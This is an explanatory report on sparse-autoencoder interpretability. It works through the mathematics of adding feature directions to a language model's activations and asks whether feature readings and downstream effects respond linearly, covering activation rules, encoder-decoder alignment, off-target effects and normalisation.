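# Do Sparse-Autoencoder Features Respond Linearly When Their Directions Are Added to a Model?

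## What SAE features are and what a linear response would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a larger model's activation vectors, which are long lists of numbers the model produces partway through its computation. The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. A feature has a direction and, for each input, a feature activation, which is a non-negative number for how much of that direction the SAE finds in the vector. Many features track something a person can name, such as a landmark, a language or a type of coding error.

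Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activation vectors while it runs and seeing what changes. If the response is linear, adding twice as much of the direction yields twice as much of the feature. Steering can work well without a linear response, and the best-known case doesn't settle whether the response is linear.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. One of these was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had learned from text alone. When the researchers held this feature at ten times the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they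 held a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

So a feature can control behaviour, but the experiment did not measure a response curve. The bridge example compares the model's ordinary output with its output at one very high setting, and either a straight line or a step could fit those two points.

### The residual stream and the SAE's equations

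Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. In steering, the experimenter adds one more vector to the sum.

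Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream vector at one token. For each feature $i$ the SAE computes

$$p_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i, \qquad f_i = \sigma(p_i),$$

and from all the features together it rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The first line is the encoder, which takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with the encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and adds a bias $c_i$ to give the pre-activation $p_i$. An activation rule $\sigma$ turns $p_i$ into the feature activation $f_i$. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each weighted by its activation, plus a bias $\mathbf{b}$. The encoder direction and the feature direction are separate learned vectors, and how much they overlap is important later in this report.

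Training minimises the SAE's reconstruction error and, in most designs, penalises the use of many features at once. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

Three activation rules are common. ReLU, which the Claude SAEs used, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU has a positive threshold for each feature and sets everything below it to zero. With a threshold of 1.5, a pre-activation of 1 becomes 0 and a pre-activation of 4 stays 4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs because the pre-activation of an absent feature is usually low but not always negative. ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias would remove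 them but also shrink every genuine activation. A threshold separates detecting whether a feature is on from estimating how strong it is.

TopK keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to GPT-2 and GPT-4. A feature can drop to zero with no change in its own pre-activation if another feature's pre-activation rises enough to push it out of the top $K$. A later variant applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active features varies between inputs. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), that number ranged from one on some samples to more than 80 on others.

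Feature activations also have no natural unit. Halving a ReLU feature's encoder weights and bias while doubling the length of its direction halves its activation but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. SAE builders usually set the scale by fixing every feature direction at length one or, as Templeton and colleagues did, by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction. An intervention strength of "10" can therefore mean ten units of length in the residual stream or ten times a feature's maximum activation, which can be very different amounts.

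### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for describing a language model's activations as a sum of directions is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made popular, each feature of the input has its own direction in activation space, and the model represents several features at once by adding their directions, each scaled by that feature's value.

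A space with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the idea that models use this room to store more features than they have dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by defining the hidden state as a sum of many more sparse features than dimensions, where the dot product of any two unit-length feature directions is below some small number $\delta$.

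Feature directions that are nearly orthogonal still overlap slightly, and this overlap causes interference. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, adding 20 units of one raises the activation's component along the other by 2. We should therefore expect some off-target response (a change in features other than the intended one) at high strengths from geometry alone.

Models can also learn overlapping directions because the overlap is useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. When words tended to occur together, the autoencoder could give them overlapping directions and use the interference to improve reconstruction, so that the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If language models do the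 same, adding one feature's direction will tend to activate related features too, because their directions overlap.

The linear representation hypothesis combines several claims, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is not one hypothesis. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, tried to separate the claims in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). The older definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considered the second claim deeper and divided it into two parts. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several features together by adding their representations. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector in the same direction represents the same feature more intensely. Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear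 function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not confident that it belonged in the definition. He was also not confident that any of the definitions would last.

A linear response to steering seems plausible if scaling a feature's direction scales the intensity of its concept, but that leaves open what intensity is. Nearly all of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might encode confidence that the concept is present or closeness to a central example, or that weak activations might partly be interference. It is hard to say what ten times the maximum activation would mean under any of these interpretations.

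Features with more than one dimension are a harder case. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that those models use such circles to do arithmetic with weekdays. In Olah's account, each point on the circle defines a ray. Moving outward along Tuesday's ray makes Tuesday more intense, and turning towards another ray changes the day.

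Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle, about 51 degrees apart, and we add the unit-length Wednesday direction to a Tuesday vector of the same length. The first unit turns the vector by 26 degrees, the second by only 9 more, and no amount will turn it past 51. But the dot product with the Wednesday direction rises by exactly one for every unit added, so the response is linear when measured by the dot product and flattens when measured by the angle.

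Under the linear representation hypothesis, *Toy Models of Superposition* states, only the map from features to activation vectors has to be linear. The model's later computation on those vectors can be nonlinear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) calls these two stages representation formation and representation use, and finds that the literature often conflates them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the model embeds features linearly, from linear accessibility, where a linear function can decode them. An SAE's decoder relies on linear representation, and its encoder, apart from the activation rule, relies on linear accessibility. Neither property implies that later layers will respond in proportion to the amount of a feature direction added.

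A feature that detects a concept well may be much less effective at making the model produce it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the SAE feature for a given concept in the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. They scored the features on two 100-point scales, one for distinguishing texts about the concept from similar-looking texts and one for steering the model's output towards the concept. The best agent's features scored 92.91 for detection and 31.47 for steering, while features chosen by experts scored 98.92 and 57.75. Even the experts' features did much better at detection than at steering, as far as two different scales can be compared.

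### Adding, multiplying and clamping

"Turning a feature up" can mean three different edits:

- Adding puts a fixed amount $\alpha$ of the feature direction into the residual stream, whatever was there before: $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. This is the edit that Tan and colleagues used.
- Multiplying scales the activation the feature already has by a factor $m$, which changes the stream by $(m-1)f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$.
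- Clamping sets the activation to a chosen value $c$, which changes the stream by $(c-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$. This was the Golden Gate edit, and the researchers applied it at every token.

If a feature has activation 2 on one token and 0 on the next, adding 6 moves both tokens by 6 units of the feature direction. Tripling the activation moves the first token by 4 units and leaves the second unchanged. Clamping to 6 moves the first by 4 and the second by 6. When a feature is inactive throughout the prompt, as in the bridge example, clamping to $c$ is equivalent to adding $c$. Otherwise, the amount that clamping adds depends on each token's original activation, so plotting a response against the clamp value gives a different curve from plotting it against the amount added. Clamping to a negative value, which the encoder never outputs, puts a negative multiple of the direction into the stream.

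All three formulas assume that the researcher keeps the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which is the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to capture. The simplest way to edit a feature would be to run the SAE, change one number in its code, and pass the decoded vector to the next layer, but this discards $\mathbf{r}$. With an SAE that explains 65% of the variance, the loss may be large, and it occurs even when the researcher changes no feature. The response curve then starts from a degraded model, and the researcher can't tell how much of any effect comes from the feature.

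Adding $\mathbf{r}$ back solves this. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the edit in a general form, which for a single feature comes to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $f_i'$ is the new activation. The reconstruction drops out, and at zero change the model runs exactly as before. Templeton and colleagues did it this way. Keeping the error does not guarantee that the edited vector resembles anything the model would produce by itself, and for this Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend further controls, among them edits of the same size in other directions and checks on off-target effects.

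### Proportional, affine and monotonic responses

People use "linear" loosely for several shapes of response. The invented readings below show the differences.

| Intervention strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Affine | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Monotonic only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Not monotonic | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In a proportional response, doubling the strength doubles the reading. In an affine response, equal steps in strength give equal steps in the reading, but the reading need not start at zero. For example, a feature that reads 3 before anything is added might read 5 at strength 1 and 7 at strength 2. Subtracting the starting value makes an affine response proportional, so a claim of proportionality should specify whether it is about the reading or the change in the reading. In a monotonic response, increasing the strength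 never lowers the reading.

The monotonic row has a correlation of 0.92 with strength even though it is far from a straight line, so a high correlation is weak evidence of linearity. The last row is perfectly proportional up to strength 2 but not beyond it, so a result applies only to the strengths tested.

### Where to take the measurement

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. A claim about a linear response must also specify the range of strengths at which the direction is added and which of three places the researcher measures the result in.

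A same-site measurement runs the SAE again on the edited vector, at the layer of the edit. It tests only whether the SAE registers the added amount, and the result follows mostly from algebra. Lee and colleagues work this out for a detector that takes the dot product of the activation with $\mathbf{v}$, the same vector that the experimenter adds. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ raises the reading by $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$, which is linear in $\alpha$ for any model. An SAE uses its encoder direction instead, so the slope depends on the overlap between the encoder and decoder directions, and the activation function can make the response nonlinear. For the same reason, clamping a feature to 6 does not ensure that the encoder will output 6 afterwards.

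A downstream measurement is taken later in the same forward pass, on features or activation vectors in later layers or on the model's next-token probabilities. It tests whether the effects on the rest of the network are proportional to the original change. An added vector stays in the residual stream until something removes it, so a later SAE may detect both the vector itself and what the layers in between wrote in response. Only those layers' contribution is evidence about how the model uses the feature.

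In a round-trip measurement, the edited model produces a text or an image, and the researcher feeds that output back in and measures the feature again. The second pass has to run without the edit, or the measurement would include the added vector itself. This method tests whether the output contains more of what the feature responds to, which is closest to what most people mean by "more Golden Gate Bridge". It also gives a smooth response inside the model the most chances to become jagged. If the model always picks its most probable next word, a steady rise in the probability of "bridge" doesn't change the text until "bridge" becomes the most probable word, when the text changes abruptly.

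## What the SAE's own equations guarantee

Of the three places to take a measurement, only the site of the edit lets us work out the result on paper. When the experimenter adds $\alpha$ times feature $i$'s direction, the encoder computes

$$p_i(\alpha)=\mathbf{e}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i)+c_i=p_i(0)+\alpha\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Adding $\alpha$ times the feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ changes the feature's pre-activation by $\alpha\,\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder direction. This holds on every input and at every strength $\alpha$. Once the feature is on, its activation equals its pre-activation, so plotting the activation against $\alpha$ gives a straight line with slope $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. The response is affine because the line starts from the pre-activation before the edit.

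The slope is the change in an active feature's SAE reading per unit of the feature's direction added to the stream. The SAE's equations don't require this slope to be 1. With a slope of 1, adding 5 times the direction raises the reading by 5. With a slope of 0.8, the reading rises by 4. With a slope of 0 it doesn't change, and with a negative slope it falls.

The arbitrary scale of feature activations does not affect the slope, as long as $\alpha$ counts multiples of the feature direction. If $\alpha$ measures length in the residual stream, we have to divide the slope by the direction's length. The examples below use directions of length one, so the slope is the same either way.

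The same equation gives the reading after a clamp. Suppose a feature has activation 2 and slope 0.8. Clamping it to 6 adds 4 units of the direction, which raises the SAE's reading by 3.2, to 5.2. If the feature starts out inactive, with a pre-activation of −1, the clamp adds 6 units and the reading is only −1 + 0.8 × 6 = 3.8.

### Thresholds and competition

For example, in a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.6, a feature with slope 0.8 and a starting pre-activation of −1 has a pre-activation of $-1+0.8\alpha$ at strength $\alpha$. This reaches the threshold at $\alpha=2$. The feature's activation is 0 up to that strength, jumps to 0.6 just above it, and then rises by 0.8 per unit of $\alpha$, reaching 3 at $\alpha=5$ and 7 at $\alpha=10$.

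Doubling the strength from 5 to 10 therefore multiplies the reading by 2.33, although the response is linear between those strengths. An experimenter who tried only strengths 0, 5 and 10 would record 0, 3 and 7 and might conclude that the response accelerates. One who tried only 0, 1 and 2 might conclude that the direction does nothing. If the feature is already on, the response can instead appear to slow down. A feature that starts at 2 reads 6 and 10 at strengths 5 and 10, so doubling the strength multiplies the reading by only 1.67, even though the increases from the starting value, 4 and 8, are proportional to the strength.

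Under TopK, the switching point also depends on other features. Suppose the SAE keeps two features per input, the two strongest other features have pre-activations of 1.5 and 1.2, and the edit changes neither. Our feature becomes active only when its pre-activation exceeds 1.2, which happens above $\alpha=2.75$. At that point, the activation of the weaker of the other two features drops from 1.2 to 0.

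| Strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Reading under ReLU | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Reading under JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Reading under TopK, two places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Weaker rival under TopK | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three rules agree from strength 3 upwards and differ below it. The range of strengths that leave the feature off varies from token to token because the starting pre-activation does. Averaging the reading over a whole text therefore gives a curve that bends upwards gradually as the feature switches on at one token after another, and becomes straight only once the feature is on at every token.

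Thresholds in real SAEs can be large enough to matter. A BatchTopK SAE can use a fixed threshold instead of selecting the largest activations in each batch, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives a threshold of 1.5846 for one with 131,000 features. With that threshold, our example feature would stay at zero until $\alpha$ reached about 3.2. This comparison is rough because SAEs differ in the scale of their pre-activations.

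As the steering strength rises, a ReLU or JumpReLU feature with a positive slope stays on once it is on, and its response is monotonic. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* describes the region where such a feature is active as everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Steering moves the activation vector along a straight line, which can cross that boundary only once.

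TopK gives no such guarantee, because a feature stays active only while its pre-activation is among the $K$ largest. If adding the target feature's direction raises $K$ other pre-activations faster than the target's own, those features will eventually fill all $K$ slots and the target's activation will fall to zero.

### Encoder–decoder overlap in trained SAEs

A simple argument suggests that slopes should be near 1. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) considers an SAE with a single feature, no biases and no sparsity penalty, which learns to reconstruct a single vector $\mathbf{x}$. Perfect reconstruction means $\mathbf{x}=f\,\mathbf{d}$, where $f=\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $f=f\,(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d})$, so the overlap $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ must be 1. But a real SAE has biases, a sparsity constraint and thousands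 of features that share the reconstruction, and standard training does not constrain the overlap.

The same-site slope equals the overlap $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, which Brzozowski and Chung call the alignment score. They computed it for every feature in three released SAEs, on the residual streams of Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. In each SAE the scores formed two clusters. Many features scored near 1, so when one of them is active, adding its direction raises its activation by almost exactly the amount added. A substantial fraction scored near 0, and adding the direction of one of these features hardly changes its own activation.

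The paper conjectures that features with scores near or below zero are uninterpretable artefacts of training. In SAEs on a layer of Pythia, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with a measure of whether a second, larger SAE learns the same feature, and 0.32 with how well a language model could explain the feature. Someone who picks features to steer because they look interpretable will therefore tend to pick ones with slopes near 1, but the second correlation is weak enough that many exceptions are possible.

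Other researchers have measured the cosine between the two directions, which ignores their lengths. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found an average cosine of about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B had clearly lower averages throughout the model. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported an average of 0.57 in SAEs for text embeddings, and the cosine was lower for features whose directions were close to another feature's.

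A cosine of 0.8 does not mean a slope of 0.8. The slope is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so with a feature direction of length one, an encoder direction of length 1.25 turns a cosine of 0.8 into a slope of 1. This can happen for a good reason. Suppose two feature directions of length one have a dot product of 0.6, and the SAE needs an encoder direction that detects the first and ignores the second. The vector

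$$\mathbf{e}_1=\frac{\mathbf{d}_1-0.6\,\mathbf{d}_2}{0.64}$$

does this perfectly. Its overlap with $\mathbf{d}_1$ is 1 and its overlap with $\mathbf{d}_2$ is 0, yet its cosine with $\mathbf{d}_1$ is only 0.8. The encoder has to lean away from the feature direction to avoid picking up the neighbour. That fits the lower cosines that *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found among crowded features.

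*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a study of more than 600 SAEs, gives another reason for the angle. A transformer's activation vectors cluster around a common mean direction. A feature whose encoder direction was within, say, 40 degrees of that mean would be active on almost every input and break the sparsity constraint. Training therefore pushes encoder directions to nearly 90 degrees from the mean, regardless of the feature directions. Zhang and Wang consider the resulting mismatch natural and benign, while Brzozowski and Chung treat poor alignment as a defect. A wide angle is compatible with a slope of 1, so the two views conflict less than they appear to. A slope near 0 is harder to call benign, because the SAE then fails to detect the vector that the feature itself contributes to the reconstruction.

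No published study appears to have edited activations, rerun a released SAE on them and reported the measured slopes. However, each slope can be calculated as a single dot product for any SAE with public weights, so a direct measurement would mainly show how often thresholds and competition interfere at the strengths people use.

It is also possible to fix the slope in advance. Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training starts from an unconstrained vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ and shifts it along the feature direction until the overlap is right:

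$$\mathbf{e}_i=\mathbf{a}_i+\frac{1-\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Every feature then has a slope of exactly 1. In tests on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead features, which are features that never activate. About 20% of the features in a standard ReLU SAE with 4,000 features were dead. Making the encoder and feature directions identical, a stricter constraint, also reduced dead features but made reconstruction worse. Reconstruction apparently works better when the two directions can differ somewhat, as in the two-feature example.

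### Responses of other features

The derivation works just as well for a feature the experimenter did not choose. Adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ changes the pre-activation of feature $j$ by

$$\alpha\,(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

If that overlap is 0.2, a strength of 5 adds 1.0 to feature $j$'s pre-activation. A pre-activation of 1.5 rises to 2.5. One that started at −0.5 rises to 0.5, which is still below a threshold of 0.6, so there is no off-target response. At strength 10, it reaches 1.5 and the feature switches on. The number of features that respond can therefore grow with the strength even though each pre-activation changes linearly. A test at low strength can easily miss side effects that appear at higher strengths.

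If an experimenter adds several feature directions at once, the change in each pre-activation is the sum of the changes each direction would cause alone. Activations may not add up this way because of the threshold. For example, if a feature has a threshold of 0.6 and a starting pre-activation of −0.5, two edits that each add 0.7 to the pre-activation leave the feature inactive when made separately but raise its activation to 0.9 when made together. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) similarly points out that two upstream features can jointly activate a target feature in a later layer even when each has a low cosine similarity with it.

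*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compared each feature direction with its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were well above what random directions would give, although few were extremely high. These cosines measure overlap between two feature directions, but the off-target response depends on one feature's direction and the other's encoder. In the two-feature example, the directions have a cosine of 0.6, yet adding the second direction leaves the first feature's reading unchanged.

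In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which adding a feature's direction raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and the strength required was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that steering a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. They estimate the push on a neighbour as the strength times the cosine between the two feature directions. This correctly gives how far the activation vector moves along the neighbour's direction, but not how much the neighbour's activation rises. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they left the study of off-target effects to later work.

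Two features can also have similar directions but very different encoders. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two features' directions and the similarity of their activation patterns can vary independently, even in an SAE that reconstructs perfectly. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that was active on "the" and another that was active on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoders had one of only 0.21. On ordinary text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times.

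Zhang and Wang then added equal lengths of each direction at positions where both features were inactive. Across 18 prompts, the two edits raised the model's score for the token "aim" by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their overall effects had a cosine of 0.94. The edits affected the rest of the model in nearly the same way, but an SAE with such different encoders could give quite different readings for them. Off-target readings, whether large or small, are therefore an imperfect guide to side effects.

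### Subtraction and input normalisation

Subtracting a feature's direction lowers its pre-activation at the same slope, but the feature's activation can't go below zero. Suppose our example feature, with slope 0.8 and threshold 0.6, starts at 3. Subtracting 3 units of its direction brings the pre-activation down to 0.6, and beyond that the activation is zero. It is the same whether we subtract 10 units or 50, even though the residual stream keeps changing. If the feature was already inactive, subtracting any amount leaves its activation at zero. For this reason, a curve that runs from negative to positive strengths will usually have a flat stretch on the left, where only a plot of the pre-activation would show the effect of subtraction.

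Subtracting a feature's direction may raise another feature's reading, even when the first feature's reading is already zero. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes antipodal features in language-model SAEs, which are pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite feature directions. Subtracting one member's direction is almost the same as adding the other's, so the second feature's reading rises while the first stays at zero. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, address the lack of negative readings more directly with an SAE for bidirectional features. It keeps the pre-activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, so a strong enough subtraction can produce a negative reading.

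Everything so far assumes that the SAE encodes the edited vector directly, but some SAEs rescale their input first. If the SAE divides every vector by the same constant, the response is still a straight line, with its slope divided by that constant. With a constant of 10, adding 5 units of length along a direction with slope 0.8 raises the pre-activation by 0.4 instead of 4. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses a similar method, removing a scaling before the encoder and restoring it after the decoder. A feature direction taken from such an SAE also needs the scaling restored, or the intervention will have the wrong size.

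If the SAE instead rescales each vector by that vector's own length, the straight line disappears. Say the SAE brings every input to length 10. The original vector has length 10 and is at right angles to both the encoder direction and the feature direction, and the feature's starting value of −1 comes entirely from its bias. The pre-activation is then

$$p_i(\alpha)=-1+0.8\,\frac{10\,\alpha}{\sqrt{100+\alpha^2}} .$$

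At strengths of 5, 10 and 20 this gives about 2.6, 4.7 and 6.2, compared with 3, 7 and 15 without the rescaling, and the reading cannot exceed 7 at any strength. Unrelated features also fall, because the added direction takes up more of the fixed length and leaves less for the original vector. For example, a feature with no bias and no overlap with that direction falls from 4 to about 2.8 at strength 10. Reusing the unedited vector's scale makes the response linear again. Transformers also normalise the stream before each later layer uses it, which makes downstream responses nonlinear but does not affect a reading taken at the same site.

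### Why a straight line is not evidence about the model

The derivation uses the activation vector, the added direction and the encoder's weights, but not the model's later layers. Replacing those layers with random numbers would therefore leave every same-site curve unchanged. An untrained SAE with random weights would also give straight lines. In an SAE with aligned training, the slope of every active feature is known to be 1 without running the model. A straight same-site line therefore tests the SAE's weights, and perhaps the experimenter's code, but does not test whether the model uses the feature.

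Liu and Deng separate what a feature reads, through its encoder direction, from what it writes, through its feature direction. They compared encoder directions with the model's input-token vectors to see which tokens a feature recognises, and feature directions with its output-token vectors to see which tokens a feature promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features had encoders that matched a coherent group of input tokens, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. By contrast, the share of features whose directions promoted a coherent group of output tokens started near zero and rose above 50% in the final layer.

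Liu and Deng tested how features affect the model's output by setting them to zero and recording the change. Removing a feature whose direction pointed to a coherent group of tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature, active at the same position but without such a group, changed that score by 0.02 to 0.13. The choice of token favours the first kind of feature, but the gap was also large across the whole vocabulary. Some of the gap may come from the size of the edits, because the pairs were matched on the length of the feature direction, but each token-promoting feature was tested at its peak activation while the comparison feature only had to be active. Still, the comparison features were active and had ordinary encoders, so their same-site responses would be just as linear, yet removing them changed the output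 very little.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined the separation using a toy network trained to compress 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. The true direction of each of these 22 is known from the network's weights. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the 8-dimensional vectors, including a good one that kept 4 features per input and a deliberately poor one that kept 13. For each true feature, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign. Bal then presented the true feature alone, set the matching SAE feature to zero and measured the change in the toy network's output.

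In the first run, the poor SAE's matching feature never activated for 17 of the 22 true features, and the good SAE's never activated for 2 of the 22. Setting such a feature to zero could not change anything, because it was already zero. The abstract overstates the result by describing the 17 as 77% of the features that pass a standard recovery test, a cosine of at least 0.90. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing. A second run under stricter computing conditions counted only the matches that passed. Of these, 3 of 18 in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one never activated, and all five had cosines of at least 0.986.

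These five failures had the same cause. The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each pair. That SAE feature was active for one member of the pair and inactive for the other, because its pre-activation was negative there. Bal calls the inactive matches causally inert, but they are inert only when removed. When Bal pushed one of these SAE features in the negative direction, the output for the true feature on which it had been inactive rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other outputs.

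The same case shows that a flat same-site line is no better evidence than a straight one. Adding the silent feature's true direction makes the SAE feature's pre-activation more negative, so its reading stays at zero at every strength even though the toy network's output responds strongly. An experimenter who relied on the reading would wrongly conclude that the intervention had failed.

The exact counts deserve little weight because they come from one toy network and two SAEs, with one random seed for each SAE in the second run. Bal also removed features only one at a time. Between the two runs, the share of true features that the poor SAE recovered rose from about 11% on average to 18 of 22. A small trial on a released GPT-2 SAE used 83 hand-written concepts and a looser cosine limit of 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and one of those matches never activated. That is too few to estimate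 how common the problem is in language models, but one clear example in the toy network is enough to show that a feature's direction, its reading and its effect on the output can fail to match.

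## Why later layers need not respond in proportion

At the site of the edit, a feature's response is a straight line because the encoder is a dot product followed by a threshold. The layers after the edit do more than that. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write one transformer block as

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{h})),\qquad \mathbf{h}''=\mathbf{h}'+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{h}')).$$

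Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream entering the block and LN is a normalisation step. Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the MLP is a layer of neurons that processes each position separately. If we add $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$ to $\mathbf{h}$, the two additions in the equation carry it unchanged to the block's output, so this part of the response is proportional to $\alpha$. The rest of the response is the change in the outputs of attention and the MLP, which can vary with $\alpha$ in almost any way.

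### Normalisation

RMSNorm, the most common normalisation step in current language models, rescales every vector to the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the vector's mean. We can ignore the learned constants and set the fixed length to 1.

Suppose the original activation has length 100 and is at right angles to a feature direction of length one. As with an SAE that rescales its inputs, adding $\alpha$ units of the direction changes the length to $\sqrt{100^2+\alpha^2}$, so the normalised component along the direction is

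$$u(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{100^2+\alpha^2}} .$$

| Intervention strength $\alpha$ | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component in the residual stream | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Component after normalisation | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Straight line from the first steps | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Original activation after normalisation | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

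Doubling the strength from 100 to 200 raises the normalised component by only 26%, and it cannot exceed 1 at any strength. The last row shows an off-target response, in which all unrelated features shrink together. The effects are also not additive. Adding 100 units each of two perpendicular directions gives each a normalised component of 0.58, compared with 0.71 when either is added alone.

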